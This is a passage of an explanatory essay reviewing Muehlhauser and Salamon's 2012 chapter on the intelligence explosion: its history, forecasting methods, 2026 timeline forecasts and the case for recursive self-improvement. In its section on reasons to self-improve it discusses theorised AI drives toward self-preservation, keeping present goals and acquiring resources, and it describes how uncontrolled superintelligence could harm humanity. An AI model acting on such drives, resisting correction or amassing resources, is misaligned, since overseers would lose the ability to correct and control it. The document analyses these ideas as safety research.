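# Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012)

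## The chapter, its terms and its place in the literature

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is a survey of arguments about machine superintelligence by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute in California. Springer published it in *Singularity Hypotheses* (copyright 2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In eighteen pages of text, Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an "intelligence explosion", a fairly rapid run of improvements in which AI improves AI. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They close with advice on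 making a controlled explosion more likely.

### The authors and the Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It aimed to make smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial. In a Reddit Q&A, Muehlhauser called it "a math research institute plus an advocacy group". It also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which attracted about 1,000 people according to the Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had arrived as an intern and spent over a hundred hours helping to write that plan. The Institute then hired him as a researcher, and by December 2011 he was running it. Salamon had co-written a 2010 Institute report on the economics of software minds.

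During its first decade the Institute published much of its work on websites. Early in 2011 Muehlhauser pointed out that it had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, and he wanted that to change. He argued that donors could tell a conference paper from a journal article, and that outsiders would find the Institute less like a cult if its views had passed review. Papers in ordinary academic prose would also reach able people who would never work through a web of interlinked blog posts, and would draw criticism, some of it useful. He soon gave the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation). He wrote that web articles seemed to have had more attention and effect than their journal counterparts. Journal articles took time, money and expertise, and reviewers resisted novelty. It was easier to collaborate with established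 academics. A chapter in a scholarly collection was a compromise between publishing on the web and publishing in a journal.

### The inherited argument

The idea is much older than the Institute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers recast this argument as premises that critics can dispute separately. He wrote "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond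 a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines.

Muehlhauser and Salamon keep this structure but give a date, 2100, where Chalmers had claimed only that AI would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries. They also combine the steps from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++ into one, and they make the stakes a claim in its own right, whereas Chalmers had discussed how to steer the outcome separately from his core argument.

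By 2012 the word "singularity" was associated with many forecasts that Muehlhauser and Salamon did not want to defend, so they begin by listing what they do not assume. They do not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue, that hardware determines the progress of software, or that technological trends are exponential. They leave open whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. Their case also does not require machines that are conscious, have human-like "intentionality" (thoughts that are about something), or run on a conventional computer architecture. Their example is the chess program, which pursues its goal very effectively without consciousness. Some famous objections therefore do not refute their case. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program which manipulates symbols does not thereby understand anything, and he could be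 right even if all three claims are true.

They also refuse to tell detailed stories about the future. They look instead for outcomes that many different paths can reach and that gain momentum once begun, as with the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. For example, a story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the steps before it, comes true about 35 percent of the time. If any one of ten independent paths would produce an outcome, and each has a 10 percent chance of occurring, the outcome happens about 65 percent of the time. According to work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the chapter cites, people tend to underrate outcomes with many paths. Muehlhauser and Salamon believe that an intelligence explosion is such an outcome.

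This is a sensible way to think about the future, but the sum depends heavily on the paths being independent. A societal collapse or an effective worldwide ban would close most paths to AI at once. The three claims also form a short chain, because nobody has to control an intelligence explosion unless human-level AI arrives and then improves itself very far. So the many-paths argument supports the individual claims more than it supports all three together.

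### What the terms mean

The printed version starts its definition of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected definitions from across the cognitive sciences and found that they converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon call this ability optimization power. They think that it misses something. Suppose two agents are equally good at getting what they want, but one of them needs far more computing time to do it. The thriftier agent seems the more intelligent of the two, so, following Yudkowsky, they divide:

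$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

By this formula, an agent that uses a tenth of another's resources to get the same results is ten times as intelligent. Read strictly, it also means that an AI given many extra processors gains optimization power but no intelligence, which Muehlhauser and Salamon concede in a footnote. They offer the definition as a starting point and suggest that a better one would measure performance over some standard set of environments and subtract a penalty for resource use. The use of a ratio to define intelligence has itself been disputed.

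Muehlhauser and Salamon use "AI" to mean general AI, which they define, in wording taken from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, as systems that "match or exceed the [intelligence] of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The bracketed word is their substitution. Drafts of the chapter had "cognitive performance" there. The change matters a little, because a machine that did everything a person can do but used a million times the resources would match human performance and fall far short of human intelligence as they define it.

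IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, does not qualify. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science, even with a month's warning to prepare. The machine they have in mind could invent technologies, acquire social skills and use them to manipulate people, and learn to navigate unfamiliar surroundings as its goals required.

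Such a machine might be built in either of two ways. A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of the brain's structures, detailed enough to reproduce human thought. Its builders would not have to understand how general intelligence works, because they would be copying software that evolution had already produced. "De novo AI" is software that people design from scratch. Muehlhauser and Salamon include symbolic, probabilistic, evolutionary and connectionist (neural network) research in this category, and they do not commit to any one approach.

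### From draft to print

In December 2011, Muehlhauser posted passages from a draft of the chapter to the discussion site LessWrong and asked for comments. A full public draft followed while the chapter was under review, and he had replaced it with a preprint by March 31, 2012.

The comments changed the printed text. To illustrate how extra research effort could speed up AI, the draft described a man digging a ditch, joined by twenty more diggers who were all on amphetamines. A reader suggested backhoes, which the diggers have in the printed version. Another reader reworded the passage on why uncertainty does not excuse anyone from making predictions, and most of the new wording was printed. A more serious objection was that "increased computational resources" could not make an AI more intelligent under the chapter's own definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede this point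 in a footnote in the printed version.

The editors settled the table of contents of *Singularity Hypotheses* in June 2012, but Springer's page for the book dates the electronic edition to April 3, 2013 and the hardback to April 13. Muehlhauser had counted the chapter among the Institute's peer-reviewed publications for 2012 and had to move it to the 2013 list. The delay also left two names for the Institute in the book. The chapter's first page gives Muehlhauser and Salamon's affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that did not exist in 2012, while the editors' introduction still places them at the Singularity Institute.

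MIRI later issued a substantively revised version, marked "This version contains changes". It omits a passage in the printed version that cites two theoretical models of general AI, AIXI and the Gödel machine, as evidence of progress. Anyone quoting the chapter therefore has to say which version they are using.

The economist Robin Hanson's two-page commentary for the volume apparently responds to a third version of the chapter, an earlier draft. Hanson treats Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry as a case of ordinary conflict between generations. He quotes them as fearing descendants superior in "social charisma", where the printed version has "social aptitude". He also quotes a clause, missing from the printed version, about having nothing of value to offer such descendants.

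### The volume and its reviewers

Eden and colleagues had sent prospective contributors fifteen questions, including what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims and whether evidence could refute it. The resulting book has twenty chapters in four parts, and most chapters are followed by at least one short commentary from another writer. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter opens the part on artificial superintelligence, and the last part is by skeptics. The Institute was well represented. Muehlhauser also co-wrote a chapter on machine ethics, and Yudkowsky contributed one on Friendly AI, the Institute's term for self-improving AI with stable and desirable goals.

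Reviewers liked the format. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, thought the printed responses kept the discussion honest. Some of the praise came from people close to the project. Hutter, whose AIXI model the chapter describes at length and whom its authors thank for comments, was glad that the singularity had become an acceptable scientific topic.

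The editors' blog, also called *Singularity Hypotheses*, carries the more critical remarks. Harold Linstone, editor in chief of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, complained that the book neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject, and he found the skeptics' part the most provocative. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that the book did not discuss whether recursive self-improvement might be provably impossible. David Wood, who chaired the group London Futurists, wrote that the contributors often seemed to be "speaking right past each other". Springer replaced that sentence with an ellipsis when it reprinted his review.

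Springer and the editors reprinted notices of the book, but none of these mentions Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, so the praise in them is not evidence about the chapter's arguments.

### Citations, and the label "early peer-reviewed"

The first work to cite the chapter was the book's own introduction, where Eden and colleagues group it with chapters that describe how machine learning has solved progressively more "intelligent" problems. That description fits only loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon do mention such advances, but they doubt that anyone knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters, and therefore that anyone can measure how far AI still has to go. Yudkowsky described the chapter better in 2013, when he recommended it as a compact overview for readers waiting for Bostrom's forthcoming book on the intelligence explosion. He also recommended Chalmers's 2010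 paper and the exchange that followed it. Yudkowsky was a founder of the Institute that produced the chapter, but his description matches what Muehlhauser and Salamon had set out to write, which was a brief review for newcomers and for specialists in only some of the relevant fields. They too referred readers to Chalmers and Bostrom for the full arguments. Bostrom's book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, after which readers no longer needed the chapter as a substitute.

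The chapter can be called an early peer-reviewed statement of AI risk, with some reservations about "peer-reviewed". Muehlhauser and Salamon thank anonymous reviewers in their final note, and the editors' blog describes the volume's essays and commentaries as peer-reviewed. But according to Springer's description, the contributors were invited, and the editors' introduction does not explain how the chapters were reviewed. Invited chapters are usually reviewed less strictly than journal articles. The changes that can be traced to particular critics came from the open comments on LessWrong.

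The word "early" is harder to defend, because several related works had already been published. Bostrom had written about the ethics of superintelligence in a 2003 conference volume. Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that almost any advanced AI would have appeared in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. Also in 2008, Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk, which Muehlhauser listed among the Institute's peer-reviewed publications. Chalmers's paper came out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) called it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

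Muehlhauser and Salamon draw on all four. Their picture of what a benevolent superintelligence could do for people comes from Bostrom, their account of an AI's likely subgoals comes largely from Omohundro, and their best-known line about the danger is a quotation from Yudkowsky. Their contribution was to compress the forecast, the mechanism and the stakes into one short argument, with references that a skeptical academic could follow up.

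## Whether human-level AI would arrive before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin their case for the first claim by warning readers not to trust forecasts of AI. Apart from weather forecasters and successful gamblers, nearly everyone gives inaccurate probabilities and is too confident of them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can. Still, nobody can avoid forecasting. Anyone deciding whether to fund AI safety research, for example, has to judge whether AI might come soon or is far off. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore review six methods of forecasting, and then list what could slow AI down or speed it up.

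### Five methods and their faults

Muehlhauser and Salamon give expert opinion little weight. They say that experts' predictions are often hardly better than laypeople's, that formal ways of eliciting expert views had not proved useful over long periods, and that nobody had shown that prediction markets work for technology. They report that few or no experts in 2012 expected AI within five years, while many expected it by 2050 or 2100. Armstrong and Sotala were just as doubtful about expert predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other, although Grace (2016) later reported an error in their paper.

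Hardware trends are easier to extrapolate, but they leave out the software. The novelist Vernor Vinge based his 1993 forecast on hardware, and he conceded ten years later that people might have enough computing power for AI and still not know how to write the software. Muehlhauser and Salamon make an exception for whole brain emulation, where the software already exists and the remaining work is largely engineering. They quote Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who thought emulating neurons and their connections would take only modestly sharper microscopes, better automation of scanning, ordinary progress in computing and a research push to infer what a neuron does from its scanned structure. Emulation would be much harder if it had to include the brain's proteins.

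A forecaster could instead track what machines can already do, but progress may not be steady. Someone who watched an infant's progress in calculus might conclude that the child would master it in the year 3000, only for the child to learn it in a spurt at 17. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a measure that rises predictably and has a known level at which AI would arrive. The nearest thing to it in 2026 is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a system completes with a given reliability. This measure has a trend, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) built forecasts on it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they say they do not know what time horizon would mark the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

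Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which might put an upper limit on how hard human-level intelligence is to create. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because only intelligent beings can ask the question, and they would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it fails almost everywhere else.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's fifth method is to count research effort instead of years. For example, a man who digs 100 meters a day would finish a 10-kilometer ditch in 100 days, but he would finish sooner if backhoes arrived. A forecaster should therefore estimate how much progress each unit of research produces and how many units to expect. They do not estimate either number.

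### The coin-toss model

The remaining method starts from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began as a field. More than fifty years without AI seems to be strong evidence that it will not arrive in the next minute, good evidence that it will not arrive in the next year, and much weaker evidence about the next few decades. Muehlhauser and Salamon turn this intuition into a simple model in a footnote. Suppose that someone tosses a coin every year to decide whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows the coin's bias. If the chance of AI in any year is *p*, the probability of 56 years without it is

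$$(1-p)^{56}$$

If the yearly chance of AI arriving were 90 percent, the probability of 56 years without it would be 10⁻⁵⁶. At 10 percent, the probability would be about 0.3 percent, and at 1 percent, about 57 percent. So the 56 years without AI are strong evidence against any yearly chance that would make AI likely next year. But they do little to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million, because 56 years without AI would be no surprise in either case.

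To get a forecast from the model, one must first decide how plausible each value of *p* was in 1956. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not choose such a prior or work out a chance of AI by 2100, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose first that every yearly chance between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. There are 88 years from 2012 to 2100, which makes 144 since Dartmouth, so

$$P(\text{no AI by 2100}) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{144}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{56}\,dp} = \frac{57}{145}$$

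The chance of AI by 2100 is then 88/145, or about 61 percent.

The answer falls to about 10 percent if orders of magnitude are equally plausible, so that a yearly chance between one in a million and one in 100,000 is initially as likely as one between one in ten and certainty. The calculation then weights each *p* by 1/*p* in both integrals and starts them at one in a million. After 56 years without AI, about three quarters of the probability is on yearly chances below one in a thousand, and at those chances AI probably won't arrive in another 88 years either.

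Davidson (2021) developed the same model at length in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on which Muehlhauser commented. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what the chapter calls AI. He rejected the uniform prior because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year. After looking at other ambitious technologies, he preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table compares these priors as of 2012.

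| Prior on the yearly chance | Years counted from | Chance of AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1956 | 61% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2008, the first conference on AGI | 95% |
| Uniform across orders of magnitude, from one in a million | 1956 | 10% |
| Davidson's central first-year chance, 1 in 300 | 1956 | 20% |

Davidson also quantified the ditch example by counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent counting calendar years, 8 percent counting researcher-years and 15 percent counting computing power. The last two were higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly. Combining the methods, he estimated an 8 percent chance by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

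One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the approach useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. This is a fair criticism, since Davidson himself found that the chance of success in the first year affected his results more than any other input and was the hardest to pin down. Muehlhauser and Salamon had offered the approach only as a starting point for forecasters to adjust as they considered other evidence.

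### Speed bumps and accelerators

Muehlhauser and Salamon name four things that could slow progress. Moore's law might end. The easy discoveries might run out, as they have in some other sciences. Society might collapse after a disaster, stopping research. Or people might decide not to build their own successors, which Chalmers and Hutter considered the most likely obstacle. A lasting worldwide dictatorship, for example, could enforce such a decision.

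Muehlhauser and Salamon list more factors that could speed up AI progress than factors that could slow it. Cheaper hardware lets researchers run brute-force methods, test more algorithms and process more data. Large collections of human-transcribed and human-translated text had already improved speech recognition and translation more than faster chips or cleverer hand-written code had. AI researchers had drawn on psychology and neuroscience for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and neural networks. The number of scientists was growing, especially in China and India, and the number of scientific publications per year worldwide rose by a third between 2002 and 2007. Companies would want machines that could replace workers, and governments and firms might race to build human-level AI first once it looked close.

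Muehlhauser and Salamon's evidence for better algorithms comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. Deep Junior needed only 0.015 trillion to do the same in 2003, so the software had become about 100 times as efficient in six years. The comparison covers only two programs and one game, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. It shows that software can improve very quickly without better hardware, but not that software for general intelligence will do so.

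Muehlhauser and Salamon do not give any of these factors a size or a probability, so a reader cannot estimate their combined effect. The lists are more useful for showing why past rates of progress might not continue.

### AIXI and the Gödel machine

In the passage that MIRI later cut, Muehlhauser and Salamon also count two theoretical designs as evidence that AI is getting closer. The first is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and it gives simpler environments more weight:

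$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards the environments that conflict with what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer can run it, because no general procedure can find the shortest program, and AIXI would need to consider infinitely many environments.

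The second design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help it achieve its goals, given its computing power. A computer could in principle run this proof search, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and finding a proof that a rewrite would help in a complicated world could take impractically long. Schmidhuber nevertheless considered the machine a blueprint for universal AI, and he rejected Chalmers's statement that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

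Muehlhauser and Salamon side with Schmidhuber in the text but qualify this in a footnote, saying that building AI is probably not just a matter of finding better approximations to AIXI. One approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker from scratch. They quote Hutter's hope that a variant might learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error alone, which he said would be "sensational".

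AI did learn the arcade games, but not through AIXI. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, still gave the Atari 2600 games as an example of something that the most general AI system could not fully master. By 2020, deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train large neural networks, had beaten a human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. These networks do not weigh every computable environment or prove anything about their own code. So Hutter was right about what a general learning program could do, but his theory did not make it possible, and the passage on AIXI is weak evidence for a forecast.

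### A "significant probability"

Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that nobody should be 90 percent confident that AI will arrive this century, because many confident predictions have failed and any of the speed bumps might delay it. They also think nobody should be 90 percent confident that it won't, for three reasons: researchers had already made difficult breakthroughs (including AIXI and the Gödel machine), several accelerators might take effect, and whole brain emulation seemed possible and relatively predictable. They therefore think there is a "significant probability" of AI by 2100. They call this claim reasonable but "not scientific", because technological forecasting is not advanced enough to support a scientific one.

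Readers of the draft found this unsatisfying. One, who had never read an article about AI, could not see how the conclusion followed from the survey and asked which of the hard benchmarks AI had already reached. Another wanted a full probability distribution over dates. Both had a point, because any probability between 10 and 90 percent would fit what Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote, and nothing in the survey narrows the range. But the chapter's argument only requires a chance high enough to justify preparing for human-level AI, and 10 percent would be enough for something so important.

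Muehlhauser returned to the subject in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he concluded there that people should not be confident that human-level AI is less than 30 years away, nor confident that it is more than a century away. In 2015 he was confident, correctly, that it would not arrive within ten years, and he gave a 70 percent probability that it would take between 10 and 120 years. He warned that he might give a different range if asked again.

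By then he had slightly more respect for surveys. The best one, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when human-level AI would arrive. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. He thought such surveys and the hardware trends together suggested AI would arrive this century, "but only weakly". He also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years.

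### The forecasts of 2026

Few experts would now consider it bold to predict human-level AI before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April and May 2026 the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, as did the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of accurate predictions. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The estimates for 2100 are close to those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which used a differently worded question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the tournament estimates at about 75 percent for superforecasters and 85 percent for experts.

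In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect much faster progress. In November 2026 they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that development is not deliberately slowed by much. Such a slowdown was the fourth of Muehlhauser and Salamon's speed bumps, and the group is urging companies and governments to bring one about.

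The milestones differ from the chapter's and from each other. Muehlhauser and Salamon require a machine to match humans in virtually all domains, using no more resources than a human does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, but the system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A superhuman AI researcher would need to excel only at AI research, so it could arrive years before a machine that met the chapter's definition.

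Even so, the milestones cannot explain the whole gap between a median of 2050 and a good chance before 2028. The two groups also weigh recent progress differently. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which the panel could not have seen in the spring. The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert predicted that METR's time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But the AI Futures Project's own models had done badly. In August, even the fastest gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the group believed it was seeing by November. The group's forecast changed so much in three months that its next one should have wide error bars too.

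Several of the accelerators on the 2012 list proved very important. Progress came largely from neural networks that researchers trained on huge datasets with ever more computing power, and better algorithms multiplied the effect of the hardware. This progress attracted investment. In 2015 Muehlhauser cited the AI scientist Stuart Russell's view that AI had become useful enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, and that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began. The shortest forecasts now depend most on "automated science", which Muehlhauser and Salamon mention in their conclusion but never discuss among the accelerators.

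Whole brain emulation has contributed almost nothing to progress toward human-level AI. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates its forecasts from software that people designed and trained, not from progress in scanning brains.

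## Whether superintelligence would follow

The second claim is that human-level AI has a good chance of leading to superintelligence, which means machine intelligence far beyond that of humanity as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who build on Good and Chalmers, spend about five pages on it. They do not number their premises, but there are four:

1. Humans are not near the ceiling of possible intelligence.
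2. Machines have advantages that brains lack.
3. Advanced AIs would have reasons to improve themselves.
4. An AI that gets better at designing AI also gets better at making the next improvement.

Muehlhauser and Salamon argue briefly that intelligence can exceed the human level. Humans may just be the first animals to evolve this kind of intelligence, and there is no reason to expect that evolution stopped at the maximum. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. Computers already far outperformed people at arithmetic and chess, and Muehlhauser and Salamon thought similar gains were possible in general reasoning and the design of technology. This premise is easy to accept, but it does not show that surpassing human intelligence would be easy.

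### The advantages of machines

The simplest advantage is size. A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, while a machine could fill a warehouse. As a rough indication of what extra hardware might do, the paper notes that human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzees', and that brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.35 among humans. This is weak support, since that correlation means brain size accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in IQ. Muehlhauser and Salamon also admit that an AI would need different algorithms to use a much larger machine.

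Machines could also think faster. Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or less, whereas people can move software to faster hardware. A reader of the draft objected that computer signals already travelled at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that faster signals would give an AI quicker reactions but not obviously anything more. How soon a program finishes its work is a clearer measure of speed. A program running ten times as fast does a year's thinking in about five weeks.

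A related advantage is "serial depth", the number of steps a system can take in sequence. Because neurons fire slowly, the brain cannot quickly do any computation that needs more than about 100 sequential steps. It makes up for this by doing many things in parallel. But for many problems, the best parallel method needs far more computation than the best sequential one, so a machine that could also run long sequences might solve them more efficiently.

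Copying may matter more than any of these. Designing the first AI would take a great deal of research, but making the second would take only hardware. If an AI becomes 10 percent better at earning money per dollar of rented hardware, its owners can replace every other AI with copies of it, whereas a person who learns something improves only themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare this to the pharmacy chain CVS, which can improve its prescription-ordering system once and install the new version in more than 4,000 stores. They allow that an AI running partly on a quantum computer might be impossible to duplicate exactly, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

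Programmers could also edit a digital mind. Magnetic stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex can improve a person's working memory by changing how readily the neurons there fire. In a whole brain emulation, programmers could adjust the same setting directly and try dozens of others. An AI with transparent, modular code would be even easier to edit. The leading systems of 2026, however, are large neural networks, which developers improve mainly by further training because nobody can read the learned parameters the way they can read source code.

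Copies that share a goal could avoid some of the problems people have in working together. Someone whose salary rises a hundredfold cannot buy a hundred times as many working hours in the day, but a "copy clan" could, if its work can be split up. Lastly, AIs might be more rational than people. Economists model people as always doing what best serves their goals. A perfectly rational agent of this kind would stay on its diet, for example, but real people are closer to Homer Simpson, a comparison Muehlhauser and Salamon borrow from another author.

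Readers of the draft doubted that copies of an AI would work together so well. If ten copies each took a different page of search results and followed up the interesting references, they would keep arriving at the same papers. They would also share blind spots. For example, a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. This is a good objection to the claim that a thousand copies would do a thousand times as much research as one, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that they would do much more than one, especially if their developers deliberately made them different.

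### Intelligence or optimization power

Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as optimization power divided by resources, so adding hardware can make an AI less intelligent in their sense. If ten times the hardware triples an AI's optimization power, its intelligence falls to three tenths of what it was.

One reader of the draft pointed out that the definition, taken literally, might make bacteria smarter than people, since bacteria achieve far less but also use far fewer resources. This reader proposed comparing agents that can take the same actions, so that someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the person in charge would count as having more options than the other players, not more intelligence. Another replied that the boundary between an agent and its resources is hard to find. Losing your hands, for example, would make it harder to take notes or write a program, and so harder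 to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands. A third preferred to describe results as a function of resources rather than divide one by the other, because twice the resources rarely bring twice the results.

The argument still holds despite these problems if one replaces "intelligence" with "optimization power" in its conclusion. What a superintelligence could do to the world, and how much AI research it could carry out, depend on its total ability to achieve its goals. Using a lot of electricity would not make it less dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon partly make this change when they conclude that AIs could far surpass humanity's "cognitive abilities and optimization power", but they go back to efficiency on the next page.

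### Reasons to self-improve

An AI would use these advantages only if it had a motive to. Muehlhauser and Salamon think it is hard to predict an advanced AI's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. But following Omohundro and Bostrom, they argue that four subgoals would help with almost any final goal. An AI will want to stay in existence, because it cannot pursue its goals otherwise. It will want to keep its present final goals, because a later version with different goals would pursue those instead. It will want to become more rational and intelligent, because it will then make better decisions. And it will want as many resources as possible, because it can use them for whatever it is trying to do. Muehlhauser and Salamon later use these "convergent instrumental goals" to argue that superintelligence could be dangerous.

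An AI would pursue these subgoals only as far as they served its final goals. One reader asked whether an AI would sacrifice itself to save two copies with similar goals. By this reasoning it should, if the copies would achieve more than it could. Bostrom also lists special cases in which an AI might want to change its final goals.

The reasoning depends on the system having fairly stable goals and planning ahead to achieve them. Another reader complained that this part of the draft built a lot of speculation on little evidence. However, an intelligence explosion does not require an AI that wants to improve. It could continue for as long as people wanted better AI, because developers can direct AI to do AI research, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. Muehlhauser and Salamon allow for this when they say that a human organization controlling a copy clan could invest the clan's gains in further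 AI development.

### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

Once programmers build an AI that is better than humans at designing AI, each improvement to the AI also improves the designer. Muehlhauser and Salamon warn against taking the "self" in "self-improvement" literally. An AI might rewrite its own code while running, build a separate successor, or work with other AIs on the next generation. They expect a large population of such machines could produce "a rapid cascade of self-improvement cycles".

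In a footnote that draws on Hanson, they explain why the acceleration might come late. While AI can do only 10 percent of the design work, people still have to do the other 90 percent at human speed. To put numbers on this, suppose that a project consists of equal-sized tasks, all of them necessary, which people do one after another. If AI can do a share *f* of them instantly and the rest take as long as before, the project speeds up by a factor of

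$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Raising automation from 50 to 51 percent increases the speed-up from 2 to about 2.04, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent increases the speed-up from 50 to 100. At 100 percent the formula divides by zero, which would mean that the project takes no time.

No real machine works instantly. If AI does its share *s* times as fast as people would, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

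The table compares instantaneous AI with AI that works 100 times as fast as people.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.98 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 98% | 50 | 33.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 50.3 |
| 100% | No limit | 100 |

The last few tasks still matter a great deal, but full automation now speeds up research by a factor of 100 at most. Waiting time could keep the speed-up much lower. If experiments and training runs take up a tenth of a project and AI cannot shorten them, the project can go at most ten times as fast. Even a speed-up of 100, which would fit a century of research into a year, is not an explosion unless the better AI that results keeps making research faster still.

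### Returns to research

Muehlhauser and Salamon do answer one argument that this process must stall. Chalmers had said that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people built it by an "extendible method", one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, so that the hardest problems in NP quickly become impractical to solve as they get larger. (The printed version has "P=NP" where the argument needs "P≠NP", which the revised version has.)

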